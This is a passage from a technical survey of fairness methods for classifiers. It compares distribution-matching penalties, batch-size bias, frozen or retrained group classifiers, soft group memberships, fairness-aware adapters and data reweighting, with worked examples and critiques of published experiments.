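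MMD² = mean k(a, a′) + mean k(b, b′) − 2 × mean k(a, b)

If the groups have the same distribution, people are on average as similar to members of the other group as to members of their own, and the terms cancel. With a Gaussian kernel, the MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Minimising the MMD pulls each score towards nearby scores in the other group and pushes it away from scores in its own.

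The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) asks whether people with similar scores also tend to have similar group labels. It averages the product of two similarities over all pairs of people:

HSIC = (1/n²) Σ k(sᵢ, sⱼ) l̃(i, j)

Here n is the number of people, sᵢ is a person's score, and l̃ is the similarity of two people's group labels after centring, which makes every row and column of the table of similarities average zero. With two equal groups, l̃ is +0.5 for people in the same group and −0.5 for people in different groups, and HSIC is one eighth of MMD². If the two groups are unequal, HSIC is a smaller multiple of MMD². For example, if group B is 10% of the batch, the same λ penalises a given MMD² only about 13% as strongly as it would with equal groups. HSIC can do more than MMD² when the sensitive attribute is a number, such as age, because a kernel on ages can replace the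 yes-or-no comparison of groups.

Wasserstein-2 distance measures how far scores would have to move for one distribution to become the other. For single numbers, sorting is enough. Risser, Vincenot and Loubes (2019), in *Tackling Algorithmic Bias in Neural-Network Classifiers using Wasserstein-2 Regularization*, define it through quantiles:

W₂² = ∫ (q_A(u) − q_B(u))² du, for u from 0 to 1

where q_A(u) is the score below which a share u of group A falls. In the first batch, the sorted scores are 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6. The paired differences are 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and the average of their squares is 0.095. Of this, 0.09 is the squared mean gap, and the other 0.005 comes from the different shapes of the two distributions.

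The gradient pulls each person's score towards that of their counterpart, the person with the same rank in the other group. The pull grows with the distance between the two scores, so the group A member at 0.8, whose counterpart scores 0.4, is pulled twice as strongly as the member at 0.5, whose counterpart scores 0.3. There is no kernel width to choose. When the groups have different sizes, a person can have several counterparts. *Convergence of empirical subgradients for optimal transport-based objectives* (Le, 2026) gives the general formula. For instance, with two people in group A and three in group B, the middle score in group B is compared with both scores in group A, with a weight of 1/6 each.

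Cauchy-Schwarz divergence, which Liu and colleagues proposed as a fairness penalty in December 2025, compares the overlap of the two score distributions p and q with their overlap with themselves:

D = −log [ (∫ p q)² / (∫ p² × ∫ q²) ]

The estimate uses the same three averages as MMD but takes their logarithms: log mean k(a, a′) + log mean k(b, b′) − 2 log mean k(a, b). The logarithms make the penalty grow without limit as the overlap disappears, so its gradient is still useful when the groups are far apart and MMD's gradient has faded. The formula also cancels differences in overall scale between the two distributions.

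Liu and colleagues prove that for two normal distributions, the Cauchy-Schwarz divergence is never larger than the Kullback-Leibler divergence, another standard measure, and they present this as an advantage. This proof is weak support on its own, because a smaller λ would also make any other penalty smaller. Their benchmark results are better evidence, and they mostly favour the new penalty on equal opportunity.

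The table shows the value of each measure on the two batches above, with a kernel width of 0.25.

| Measure | 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.6, 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean gap | 0.30 | 0 |
| Mutual information | 0.046 | 0 |
| MMD² | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| HSIC | 0.068 | 0.12 |
| W₂² | 0.095 | 0.16 |
| Cauchy-Schwarz divergence | 0.87 | 1.87 |

The four measures that compare distributions all give the second batch a worse score, although its averages are equal. The values for a single batch differ by a factor of up to 19, which is one reason a value of λ that works for one penalty can't be reused for another.

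### Comparing people with the same true label

All of these penalties target demographic parity, and all of them adapt to equal opportunity or equalized odds by limiting the comparison to people with the same true label. For equal opportunity, the mean gap becomes

λ × |mean score of truly positive people in A − mean score of truly positive people in B|

In the first batch, the truly positive people score 0.9 and 0.8 in group A and 0.6 and 0.4 in group B. The means are 0.85 and 0.50, so the penalty is 0.35λ. It does not depend on the scores of the four truly negative people. Equalized odds adds the same term for them, with means of 0.55 and 0.30, which brings the total penalty to 0.60λ.

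*Toward Fairness via Maximum Mean Discrepancy Regularization on Logits Space* (Chung, Chiu and colleagues, 2024) penalises differences between groups in the model's raw outputs, or logits, using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). For each batch, the penalty is the squared MMD between groups among examples whose true label is positive, plus the squared MMD between groups among those whose true label is negative. Earlier methods approximated the distribution of outputs with a normal curve, which cannot represent two separate peaks, or with a histogram, whose accuracy depends on the choice of bins. On CelebA, with "attractive" as the label and men and women as the groups, the equalized odds gap fell from 23.7 points to 2.5, and accuracy fell from 82.6% to 80.8%.

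The choice of comparison matters because a penalty reduces only the gap it measures. When Monnier and colleagues penalised differences in overall accuracy on Adult, those differences vanished, but the demographic parity gaps barely improved and the gaps in true positive rate sometimes got worse.

### Small batches and rare groups

Training estimates the penalty from one batch at a time, and a batch may contain very few of the truly positive people that an equal opportunity penalty uses. If a group makes up 10% of the data and a quarter of its members are truly positive, a random batch of 64 contains 1.6 truly positive members of that group on average, and about one batch in five contains none. Monnier and colleagues saw this effect on the Adult dataset, where negative labels outnumber positive ones three to one. Their equal opportunity penalty worked less well than the two penalties that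 use everyone, particularly for non-white subgroups.

Noise does not average out over many batches. Suppose that in both groups half of the people score 0.2 and half score 0.8, so the true gap is zero. A batch with one person from each group has a gap of 0.6 half of the time, so the average penalty is 0.30. With four people from each group it is 0.16, and with 16 it is still 0.08. Rychener and colleagues prove that the batch estimate is biased upwards for a broad class of distances. Training can lower this false penalty only by moving everyone's scores closer together, so the penalty discourages confident predictions even when there is no disparity to remove.

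Rychener and colleagues correct the bias for squared MMD. The usual estimate of mean k(a, a′) includes each person's similarity to themselves, which is always 1 and makes each group look more tightly clustered than it is. Leaving out these self-comparisons gives an estimate that is right on average. In the first batch, this lowers the estimate of squared MMD from 0.55 to 0.39. The same correction works for the squared mean gap, which equals squared MMD when the similarity of two scores is their product.

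The corrected estimate needs at least two people from each group, so when data arrive as a stream, Rychener and colleagues keep adding people to a batch until it has them. Such batches contain too many members of the group that was missing, so the method gives those people less weight in the task loss. With a fixed dataset, it is easier to draw a set number of people from each group for every batch.

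Khatti and colleagues prove that drawing fixed numbers of examples from groups A and B in each batch makes the gradient of the signed gap (mean of A minus mean of B) correct on average. The gradient of the squared gap can still be biased. It equals twice the gap times the gap's gradient, and when both factors are estimated from the same batch, their errors are correlated, which biases the product.

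The correction clearly helped in experiments with small networks, which had a single hidden layer of 16 or 20 units. On a dataset with 1,413 people for training, training without the penalty gave an accuracy of at least 80% and a gap of about 20 points at the worst threshold. Adding the uncorrected penalty reduced the gap, but the results depended heavily on batch size. With the corrected penalty, accuracy was high and the gap low at almost every batch size. In a separate test on simulated data that changed over time, uncorrected training with batches of four stopped improving after about 500 examples, while batches of 50 were still improving after 4,000. It is unclear how much the correction helps a deep network with batches of several hundred.

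Larger batches reduce both noise and bias, but the kernel-based penalties compare every pair of people, so doubling the batch quadruples the computation and memory required. Liu and colleagues consider these demands modest at typical batch sizes. Wasserstein-2 requires only sorting. Risser and colleagues instead reduce its noise by calculating the two score distributions from the whole training set, or from a large random sample of it, and using the batch only for the gradient. The network must then also score many people outside the batch.

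The kernel width σ also causes problems. In the second batch, a width of 0.01 makes every score similar only to itself. MMD² is then 1.5, but the gradient is practically zero because a small change in a score barely affects its similarity to the other group's scores. With a width of 10, all scores look alike, and MMD² is close to the squared mean gap divided by σ², which is zero here because the groups have the same mean. Liu and colleagues use the common rule of setting σ to the median distance between pairs of scores, which gives 0.25 for the first batch. Rychener and colleagues avoid choosing a width in their experiments by using the energy distance, a version of MMD built from ordinary distances between scores.

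Small batches cause more problems for stricter methods. *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* (2026) enforces a fairness limit on each batch instead of adding a penalty. It warns that this may restrict the model too much when batches are small, even if every batch has the same proportion of each group. A small batch may by chance contain strong candidates from one group and weak ones from the other, and the limit prevents the model from treating them differently.

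Le proves that as the number of people in the sample grows, the gradients of the Wasserstein-2 penalty approach those for the whole population, so training on a large sample ends near a solution for the population. The proof assumes a smooth model, which excludes networks with the popular ReLU activation because it has a kink at zero. The proof also doesn't cover Wasserstein-1, which uses absolute differences instead of squares. In toy problems with a non-smooth distance and model, Le found false minima that persisted however large the sample was.

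### An early test on photographs

Risser and colleagues were among the first to demonstrate a whole-distribution penalty on a deep image classifier. They trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, to predict the CelebA label "attractive", with "young" and "not young" as the groups. The task loss was the squared error between score and label. They trained many classifiers, with λ from 0 to 0.01, and measured disparate impact, which is the lower group's share of positive predictions divided by the higher group's. A value of 1 means parity, and US employment practice uses 0.8 as a rule of thumb for the lowest acceptable value.

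The ratio reached about 0.6 with little loss of accuracy, but exceeded 0.8 only with a large loss. Above λ = 0.005, training became unstable. Some runs resembled those with a slightly smaller λ. Others reached a ratio above 0.8, but their mean squared error was over 0.2, compared with 0.25 for giving everyone a score of 0.5. Others were just as inaccurate, with a ratio of only about 0.3. The instability that critics associate with adversaries can therefore occur without an adversary.

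A second version of the penalty compared the distributions of squared errors instead of scores. It brought the accuracy for the two groups very close together with little loss of overall accuracy. Under this version, scores rose most for people with glasses or relatively dark tans and fell most for women with very pale skin and no glasses. Glasses were 4.7 times as common among the people labelled "not young", so the penalty had apparently made the network rely less on features that stood in for age.

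The experiment is now mainly of historical interest, but later work suggests that the task itself is hard. Using the same network, label and groups, Chung and colleagues lowered the equalized odds gap from 20.7 points to 11.2, a much smaller reduction than they achieved between men and women.

### Setting the penalty weight

A direct penalty has one setting that is difficult to choose, its weight λ. A developer usually wants a particular result, such as a gap below 5 points, but can only set λ and measure the gap that results. Khatti and colleagues found that a stronger penalty did not always reduce the disparity on law school data. When Liu and colleagues raised the weight of the Cauchy-Schwarz penalty from 0.01 to 0.05 on Adult, the demographic parity gap fell from 6.7 points to 2.8, but it grew again at 0.1. The weight needed also depends on the fairness criterion. Monnier and colleagues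 needed a weight of about 0.16 for demographic parity and about 12.6 for equal opportunity to bring every difference between eight subgroups on Adult below 20 points.

Khatti and colleagues propose replacing the penalty with a hard constraint, so that training minimises the task loss subject to a stated limit on the disparity. On Adult, they required each sex's share of positive predictions to be at least 80% of the other's, and the classifier met this limit with an accuracy of 81.4%. Each training run takes more computation, but the method avoids the repeated runs needed to find λ. The main results are for networks with at most two hidden layers, trained with full-batch gradients and evaluated on the training data, although the appendix reports similar figures for test data. For deep networks, the penalty remains the simpler choice.

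### When the recorded labels are wrong

Supporters also argue that a penalty on predictions can make a classifier more accurate if the labels are biased. Rychener and colleagues give an example in which 70% of people with a certain qualification succeed and 30% of those without it do, in both groups. The recorded labels are correct for group A, but in group B the recorded success rate is 40% with or without the qualification. The classifier that best fits these labels approves only qualified people in group A, and is wrong about the true outcome for 40% of people. Under demographic parity, the classifier approves every qualified person and is wrong for 30%. However, its error against the recorded labels rises from 35% to 40%, so a test set with the same bias would show a loss of accuracy.

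Risser and colleagues created a similar situation with images of handwritten digits, which the network had to sort into 0 to 4 and 5 to 9. They turned a random half of the images upside down and mislabelled 65% of the upside-down sevens in the training data, but kept the test labels correct. With the Wasserstein-2 penalty, the share of upside-down images of 5 to 9 that the network classified correctly rose from 83% to 91%. Accuracy rose from 92% to 93% for all upside-down images and fell from 96% to 95% for the rest.

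Both examples assume that the true outcomes follow the same pattern in the two groups. Rychener and colleagues also describe a case where this assumption fails. An employer sets salaries by predicting skill from university grades. For younger applicants, skill equals their grades, but for older ones it depends on work experience, which the data do not include. The most accurate prediction follows the grades of younger applicants and gives all older applicants the same average value. Demographic parity requires predictions to have the same distribution in both age groups, so the classifier must also rank older applicants by their grades, which are unrelated to their skill, and their salaries become in effect random.

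## The case for a frozen, pretrained group classifier

An adversary and a direct penalty both need a group label for every person in the training data. The alternative is to train a group classifier once, on a small or separate set of people whose group is known, and then freeze it. The task classifier then trains on data without group labels and uses the frozen group classifier as a reference.

The group-labelled set can be small. In *Fair Text Classification via Transferable Representations*, Leteno, Perrot and colleagues (2025) trained a group classifier on 1% of the Bias in Bios training data, about 2,570 biographies. It identified gender in the test data with 99% accuracy, partly because the text still contained pronouns and other gender markers. The labelled data can also come from another source, like the X-rays from other hospitals in *FairLLaVA*, or a compliance department can hold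 the labels without ever showing them to the developers.

An organisation can also measure a frozen group classifier's accuracy before training starts and rely on that figure afterwards, provided that the classifier's input stays the same. Freezing is therefore much safer for a group classifier that takes biographies as input, since these do not change during training, than for one that takes the task classifier's representations of them, which change at every step.

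### Predicted memberships in place of labels

A group classifier that reads the input can supply the labels missing from any of the direct penalties. For each person it gives a probability q of belonging to group A. This works as a soft membership: someone with q = 0.7 counts as 0.7 of a member of group A and 0.3 of a member of group B. If s is the task classifier's score, the group means become

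mean score of A = Σ q s / Σ q

mean score of B = Σ (1 − q) s / Σ (1 − q)

and the mean-gap penalty compares these two means.

Rounding q to a yes-or-no label can distort the estimated gap. Suppose a lender has 100 applicants from each of two neighbourhoods. Group A makes up 70% of the first neighbourhood and 30% of the second, and the group classifier's only input is the neighbourhood. The lender approves everyone in the first neighbourhood and nobody in the second. The true approval rates are 70% for group A and 30% for group B, a gap of 40 points. The soft memberships also give a gap of 40 points. Rounded labels put the whole first neighbourhood in group A and the whole second in group B, so the estimated gap is 100 points. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (2018), which proposed the weighted estimate, has a toy case with the same two results and another in which rounding turns a gap of 10 points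 into 46.

The weighted estimate is right on average if q is the true probability of membership given everything that the task classifier sees. Applicants with identical inputs get identical scores, so it makes no difference which of them belong to group A. The estimate can fail when the task classifier sees more than the group classifier does. If the lender also had information that led it to refuse the 30 members of group B in the first neighbourhood, the true gap would rise from 40 points to 70, but the estimate would fall to 28. This matters in practice because Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, a common way to estimate group membership in the United States, uses only surname and address.

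A small set of people whose groups are known can help correct the error. *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups* (2020) uses such a set to estimate how likely each person is to belong to a group, given their predicted group, their true label and the task classifier's decision. Because these estimates depend on the decision, they can reflect refusals that fall mainly on one group. In *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features*, Elzayn and Black (2023) instead use the known groups to calculate upper and lower limits on the true disparity, and train the task classifier with these limits. Their limits were up to 5.5 times tighter than those of earlier methods.

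The weights also work for error rates. *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) estimates a group's false negative rate as Σ q Y(1 − Ŷ) / Σ q Y, where Y is 1 for truly positive people and Ŷ is 1 for those the classifier marks positive. An equal opportunity penalty can replace the decision Ŷ with the score s. Using the weights for error rates also assumes that the true label gives no information about group beyond what q captures.

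Soft memberships also change whom the penalty affects. In a batch where the memberships in each group add up to four, the mean-gap penalty pushes a person's score with a strength of λ(2q − 1)/4. That is 0.25λ for someone certain to be in group A, 0.15λ at q = 0.8, and zero at q = 0.5. The penalty therefore has little or no effect on the scores of people whose group is unclear. With rounded labels, it would push their scores as hard as everyone else's, sometimes in the wrong direction.

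*Learning Fair Classifiers with Partially Annotated Group Labels* (2021) keeps yes-or-no labels but uses a confidence threshold when assigning them, because wrong labels can carry errors into the fairness training. Results from *FairSplit* (2026) seem to justify this concern. Flipping 30% of the group labels removed the benefit of its method, while deleting 30% of them preserved most of the benefit.

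q depends only on the input, so the task classifier cannot change it, and a developer can calculate it once for the whole dataset and store it. Like any direct penalty, this one may still leave information about the group in the representation.

### When the frozen classifier reads the representation

A group classifier placed on the representation is meant to remove that information, but the encoder can defeat a frozen one without removing anything.

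Suppose the representation has two coordinates. Before task training, the first is 1 for everyone in group A and −1 for everyone in group B, and the second is 0 for everyone. A group classifier trained on these vectors puts all its weight on the first coordinate. If its probability for group A is the sigmoid of three times this coordinate, it assigns a probability of 95% to each person's true group.

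Now the group classifier is frozen, and the encoder trains on the task loss plus a penalty that pushes the predicted group probability towards 50%. Setting the first coordinate to 0 for everyone reduces the penalty to zero. If knowing the group helps with the task, the encoder can lower the task loss by keeping that information in the second coordinate, for example by moving group A to (0, 1) and group B to (0, −1). The frozen classifier then gives everyone a probability of 50%, but a fresh probe that reads the second coordinate identifies everyone's group correctly.

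A penalty that rewards errors instead of uncertainty is even easier to satisfy. The encoder only has to swap the signs of the first coordinate, because the frozen classifier, unlike an adversary, never relearns the rule. The swap raises the classifier's loss from 0.05 to 3.05. Tripling the size of the coordinate raises the loss to 9, and larger coordinates increase it without limit.

More coordinates make the problem worse. With two groups, a linear classifier's output changes along only one direction, so a representation with 300 coordinates has 299 directions in which the encoder can store the group without changing that output. A deeper classifier is sensitive to more directions, but it was trained only on the original encoder's vectors, so its output on very different vectors is unreliable.

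Work on hiding gender in photographs shows how large the difference can be. *Semi-Adversarial Networks* (2017) trains a network to alter face images so that one auxiliary gender classifier fails on them while a face matcher still recognises the person. *SensitiveNets* (Morales, Fierrez and colleagues, 2019) passed CelebA photographs altered in this way through a face recognition network and trained new gender classifiers on the resulting vectors. One of these classifiers, a neural network, was 99.3% accurate, compared with 99.5% on the original photographs.

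Later work on altering photographs treats confounding unseen classifiers as a separate problem. *FlowSAN* (2019) distinguishes between confounding a different gender classifier and confounding any unseen one, and says semi-adversarial networks can do only the first. *Gender Privacy* (2018) combined several altering networks and tested them on nine gender classifiers not used in training. It concluded that the networks had to differ from one another for the method to work on unseen classifiers. The test favored the method, though, because for each face it used whichever altered version worked best given the person's true gender.

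### Retraining the group classifier between stages

Morales and colleagues start with pretrained detectors of gender and ethnicity, but retrain them instead of leaving them frozen. They pass the vectors from a trained face recognition network, ResNet-50, through three new layers, which they train one at a time. After training each layer, they retrain the detectors on its output, so that the next layer can remove gender and ethnicity information that the previous detectors missed. They report that fewer than three layers were not enough.

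The penalty for each face is log(1 + |0.9 − P|), where P is the probability that the detector gives to one fixed class, such as "male". The penalty is 0 when P is 0.9, 0.34 when P is 0.5 and 0.59 when P is 0.1. If the fixed class is "male", the layers learn to make every face look male to the detector, so the penalty mainly acts on women's vectors.

After this treatment, new neural networks predicted gender with 58.8% accuracy, down from 97.7%, and ethnicity (three classes) with 55.1%, down from 98.8%. Accuracy at deciding whether two photographs show the same person fell from 98.4% to 95.8%. On CelebA, which was not used to train any of the layers, a new network still identified gender 65.7% of the time.

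Morales and colleagues also tested whether reducing gender information would reduce disparities. They built a skewed training set from CelebA in which 70% of the people labelled "attractive" were women and 70% of the rest were men, then evaluated the classifier on equal numbers of each sex. With less gender information, accuracy rose from 74.3% to 77.7%. The true positive rate fell from 92.6% to 81.4% for women and rose from 62.6% to 87.5% for men, so a gap of 30 points in favour of women became one of 6 points in favour of men. The design explains part of the accuracy gain, because gender helped predict the label in the training data but was misleading in the test data.

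SensitiveNets suggests that a group classifier can reduce the number of labels needed even if it isn't frozen. It trained its detectors on only 3,000 of the dataset's 24,000 people and used the other 21,000 for the recognition task. *Human-Centric Multimodal Machine Learning* (2023) used the same method in a recruitment testbed to give each profile a second face vector without gender and ethnicity.

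De Moura Matos, Sad Saoud and colleagues (2026), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, give a theoretical reason for retraining the group classifier. They freeze the task classifier instead and learn which of its neurons to switch off, while a group classifier estimates how much information about the sensitive attribute remains in the representation. If the group classifier is perfect, the mutual information between its predictions and the attribute is an upper limit on how much of that information the task classifier's last layer can use. Switching off neurons changes the representation, which would make a fixed group classifier less accurate, so the limit would no longer hold. They therefore update the group classifier on every batch and train it further at regular intervals.

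### Independence from the group classifier's features

Another design keeps the group classifier on the fixed input, where freezing is safe, but uses more than its final prediction. Its hidden features serve as a reference, and the task classifier's features must become statistically independent of them. Leteno, Gourru and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Text Classification with Wasserstein Independence*, introduced this method as Wasserstein Fair Classification, and the 2025 paper extends its theory and experiments. The objective is

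total loss = task loss + λ × W₁(matched pairs, shuffled pairs)

where W₁ is the Wasserstein-1 distance, the smallest average distance that points must move to turn one collection into the other. On Bias in Bios, training works as follows.

1. BERT, a pretrained language model, turns each biography into a vector of 768 numbers. Its weights never change.
2. The frozen group classifier, a small network with two hidden layers, reads this vector. Its last hidden layer produces 300 numbers, called z_a, from which it predicts the group.
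3. The task classifier is a network of the same kind and reads the same vector. Its last hidden layer produces another 300 numbers, called z_y.
4. The procedure joins each person's z_y to their own z_a to make a matched pair. It then shuffles the z_a vectors within the batch to make pairs from different people.
5. A third network, the critic, gives each pair a number. It trains to make the average for matched pairs exceed the average for shuffled pairs by as much as possible. After every update, the procedure clips the critic's weights to between −0.01 and 0.01. Without such a limit, the critic could enlarge the difference indefinitely by scaling up its output.
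6. The task classifier trains to lower the cross-entropy plus λ times this difference.

After training, the organisation keeps only the task classifier.

A small example shows why shuffling measures dependence. Suppose each vector is a single number, both z_y and z_a are 1 for group A and 0 for group B, and the groups are the same size. The matched pairs are (1, 1) and (0, 0), each half of the time. Shuffling produces (1, 1), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), each a quarter of the time. Half of the matched pairs must move a distance of 1 to reproduce the shuffled collection, so W₁ is 0.5. A critic that scores a pair 1 if its two numbers are equal and 0 otherwise gives the same value, because its average score is 1 for matched pairs and 0.5 for shuffled ones. If z_y were 0.5 for everyone, shuffling would not change the collection of pairs, and the distance would be zero.

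In the two-coordinate example, the encoder could hide the group in a coordinate that the frozen classifier ignored. This does not work here because the critic reads all of z_y and keeps training, so it can adapt when the encoder moves the information. But the critic, like an adversary, can lag behind the task classifier and underestimate the dependence. The critic takes 20 steps for every 5 of the task classifier on Bias in Bios, and 5 for every 5 on Moji. The weight clipping also makes the estimate wrong by an unknown factor.

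Leteno and colleagues prove that the distance W₁, when computed on the predicted label and the true group instead of hidden features, is proportional to a weighted sum of demographic parity gaps. With two groups of equal size, a yes-or-no decision and distances measured by summing absolute differences, it equals the demographic parity gap. Further inequalities relate this quantity to the distance between hidden features, with an added term for the group classifier's errors. These bounds also depend on how confident both networks are, and are too loose to guarantee a particular gap.

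### Results on tweets and biographies

Leteno and colleagues compared their method with plain training on Moji and Bias in Bios. Their fairness score is 100 minus the root mean square of the per-class true positive rate gaps. Accuracy is the average of the per-class accuracies. The table also shows versions that use other layers of both networks, and one that replaces z_a with the predicted binary group label. All figures are averages of five runs.

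| Version | Moji accuracy | Moji fairness | Moji leakage | Bios accuracy | Bios fairness | Bios leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 72.3 | 61.2 | 87.9 | 82.3 | 85.1 | 98.0 |
| Last hidden layer (main method) | 75.2 | 91.4 | 86.9 | 82.4 | 89.0 | 96.5 |
| First hidden layer | 74.3 | 80.8 | 85.6 | 81.9 | 86.7 | 96.5 |
| Output layer | 73.5 | 70.2 | 64.5 | 82.1 | 87.5 | 87.0 |
| Predicted group label | 72.2 | 65.0 | 81.0 | 82.6 | 87.5 | 92.0 |

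On Moji, the main method cut the true positive rate gap from 38.8 points to 8.6 and raised accuracy by 2.9 points. The accuracy gain would make sense if dialect and sentiment were more closely linked in the training tweets than in the test tweets, as gender and attractiveness were in the skewed photographs of Morales and colleagues. On Bias in Bios, the method cut the gap from 14.9 points to 11.0, a statistically significant change, with no significant change in accuracy.

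The fairness penalty affected accuracy differently with a stronger text encoder. Leteno and colleagues repeated the Bias in Bios experiment with SFR-Embedding-2 R, a Mistral-based model that topped a leading text-embedding benchmark in July 2024. Training without the penalty gave an accuracy of 85.5% and a fairness score of 86.1. Adding the penalty raised fairness to 90.0 and lowered accuracy to 85.2%, a small but statistically significant loss.

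The leakage figures are hard to reconcile with the theory. If z_y were independent of z_a, a probe on z_y could use only the information about gender that z_a lacks. On Bias in Bios, the group classifier is 99% accurate, so z_a captures almost all the information about gender, and the probe should do little better than guessing. But the probe was right 96.5% of the time. The penalty evidently made the predictions less dependent on gender while leaving gender almost as easy to predict from z_y. The last layer may rely less on the part of z_y that encodes gender, but the experiments do not establish this.

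The other versions also show a mismatch between leakage and fairness. Using the output layer lowered leakage on Moji by 23 points, far more than the main method did, but achieved less than a third of its fairness gain. Predicted labels also lowered leakage more than the main method, but left fairness on Moji only 4 points above plain training. One possible reason is that the group classifier was only 88.5% accurate on Moji, and a yes-or-no label discards the classifier's uncertainty and everything else in z_a. On Bias in Bios, where the labels were nearly always right, using them reduced fairness by only 1.5 points.

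Raising the penalty weight λ lowers leakage but does not always improve fairness. On Bias in Bios, increasing λ from 1 to 100 lowered leakage from 96.7% to 77.7%, but fairness also fell, from 89.0 to 87.9, and accuracy fell from 82.4% to 81.2%. A developer who wanted small disparities on that dataset would have no reason to raise λ above 1. On Moji, fairness rose from 91.4 to 94.7, but accuracy fell by more than 7 points to 67.9%, and leakage fell only from 86.9% to 83.0%.

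The Moji results at low λ show a weakness in how researchers choose between models. With λ = 0.1, the reported accuracy is 50.4% and the fairness score is 99.5. Leteno and colleagues explain that their selection rule, which looks for the best combination of accuracy and fairness, picked a classifier from the start of training, when it was no better than chance and so equally poor for both groups. Selecting for accuracy would have given 73.0% accuracy and a fairness score of 68.5.

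This selection rule also qualifies the claim that the method works without group labels. The task classifier is trained without them, but Leteno and colleagues chose the settings and the final model by their fairness on validation data, and measuring that fairness requires group labels. An organisation without any would have to use predicted groups or settings borrowed from another dataset instead.

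A variant aimed at equal opportunity calculates the penalty only on examples that the task classifier gets right. It did no better, with fairness scores of 91.0 on Moji and 89.0 on Bias in Bios. The method could in principle also handle a numerical attribute such as age, since the critic doesn't require separate groups, but Leteno and colleagues had no suitable dataset to test this.

### A frozen adapter shared between two organisations

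*Fairness-Aware Low-Rank Adaptation Under Demographic Privacy Constraints* (Kamalaruban, Burrell and colleagues, 2025) considers a case in which the developer isn't allowed to receive even a group classifier. The developer has photographs with task labels, and a compliance officer has similar photographs with gender labels. Both start from the same pretrained image network, a vision transformer with 86.6 million weights, and may exchange only adapters, not data or the final layer that makes predictions.

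An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes a network's behaviour while the original weights stay fixed. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) builds each change to a weight matrix by multiplying two thin matrices. At the rank of 4 used here, adapting a 768 × 768 matrix takes 6,144 new weights instead of 589,824. The officer trains an adapter to predict gender, which the developer can then use in three ways.

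- **Unlearning** subtracts a multiple of the frozen gender adapter from the network, then trains a task adapter on what remains.
- **Adversarial training** alternates between the two adapters and uses gradient reversal on the gender adapter, which therefore keeps changing.
- **Orthogonality loss** keeps the gender adapter frozen and outside the network, and adds a penalty meant to make the task adapter's weights perpendicular to it.

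Kamalaruban and colleagues tested these on three CelebA labels and on predicting whether people in UTKFace are over 40. The table gives the gap in true positive rate between men and women, in percentage points, as the average and spread over three runs from different random starting points.

| Task | Plain training | Unlearning | Adversarial training | Orthogonality loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bald | 43.3 ± 18.1 | 42.9 ± 0.3 | 2.5 ± 0.7 | 1.7 ± 0.2 |
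| Wearing a hat | 2.8 ± 0.6 | 0.9 ± 0.7 | 1.3 ± 0.4 | 1.2 ± 0.2 |
| Smiling | 4.2 ± 0.3 | 4.8 ± 0.2 | 3.2 ± 1.3 | 4.2 ± 0.2 |
| Over 40 (UTKFace) | 7.0 ± 0.6 | 8.6 ± 1.0 | 5.7 ± 1.3 | 7.6 ± 0.4 |

The orthogonality loss gave the largest improvement, on "bald", and accuracy rose from 98.3% to 98.6%. Adversarial training closed the gap almost as well but made the classifier much less useful, because fewer than a third of the people it marked as bald were bald, compared with 57.5% under plain training.

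The result for "bald" depends on very few people. The test set had about 30,000 photographs, and the published rates imply that the plain classifier marked only about six women as bald, some of them wrongly. With so few bald women, the gap changes by tens of points if the classifier recognises one or two more. This would also explain the spread of 18.1 between runs.

On the UTKFace age task, where both sexes are well represented in the positive class, the orthogonality loss did not narrow the true positive rate gap, which went from 7.0 to 7.6 points, or the demographic parity gap, which went from 20.4 to 20.7. It also did not narrow the true positive rate gap for smiling, so Kamalaruban and colleagues' claim that the method "consistently reduces bias" does not hold for every task. The adversarial variant, whose gender adapter was not frozen, lowered the demographic parity gap on UTKFace to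 18.1 points, but accuracy fell from 89.7% to 87.2%.

There is also a problem with the published formula. For each pair of matrices, with T from the task adapter and G from the gender adapter, the penalty is

‖TᵀG − I‖²

where I is the identity matrix and the bars mean the sum of the squared entries. If the columns of T are perpendicular to those of G, then TᵀG is zero and the penalty is 4, one for each rank. If T and G are the same matrix with perpendicular columns of length 1, then TᵀG = I and the penalty is zero. As printed, then, the formula rewards the task adapter for aligning with the gender adapter. A penalty for orthogonality would be ‖TᵀG‖².

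This may be only a misprint, because the same objective has another term that keeps each task matrix's own columns perpendicular and of length 1, and subtracting I is correct there. But if the experiments used the printed formula, the improvement on "bald" came from making the task adapter more like the gender adapter, which is the opposite of the stated explanation.

Even the corrected penalty would separate only the adapters' weights. Two adapters with perpendicular weights can still respond to correlated features of a photograph, and the pretrained network beneath them keeps whatever it already encodes about gender. The privacy protection is also limited, because the gender adapter is designed to make gender easy to read, and a developer with a few labelled photographs could train a new final layer to predict it.

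## The case for changing the data or the decision thresholds instead

Adversaries, direct penalties and frozen group classifiers all add a term to the training loss. Critics of this approach would keep the loss unchanged and train the model to estimate as accurately as possible how likely each person is to repay a loan or have a disease. In their view, the developer should correct the data if a correlation between group and label skews the estimates, and change the decision rule if accurate estimates still lead to unequal decisions. An organisation can then decide openly, after training, how much accuracy to give up for equality, and revise that decision within minutes. With a penalty, that choice is hidden in the weight λ, and changing it requires another training run.

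### Reweighting and balanced sampling

Kamiran and Calders, in *Data Preprocessing Techniques for Classification without Discrimination* (2012), describe several ways to correct the data, including changing some of the labels. The most widely used is reweighting, which the fairness toolkits AIF360 and Holistic AI both include. It multiplies each person's loss by

weight = P(group) × P(label) / P(group, label)

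The numerator is the share of people who would have this combination of group and label if the two were independent, and the denominator is the share who actually have it. In the lending example, 90 of the 200 people repay, so 45 of the 100 people in each group would repay if group and repayment were independent.

| | People | Expected if independent | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, repays | 60 | 45 | 0.75 |
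| Group A, does not repay | 40 | 55 | 1.375 |
| Group B, repays | 30 | 45 | 1.5 |
| Group B, does not repay | 70 | 55 | 0.786 |

In the weighted data, both groups have a base rate of 45%. An error on a creditworthy person in group B adds twice as much to the loss as the same error in group A. If a postcode predicts repayment only because it reveals the group, using it no longer lowers the loss, so training no longer favors it.

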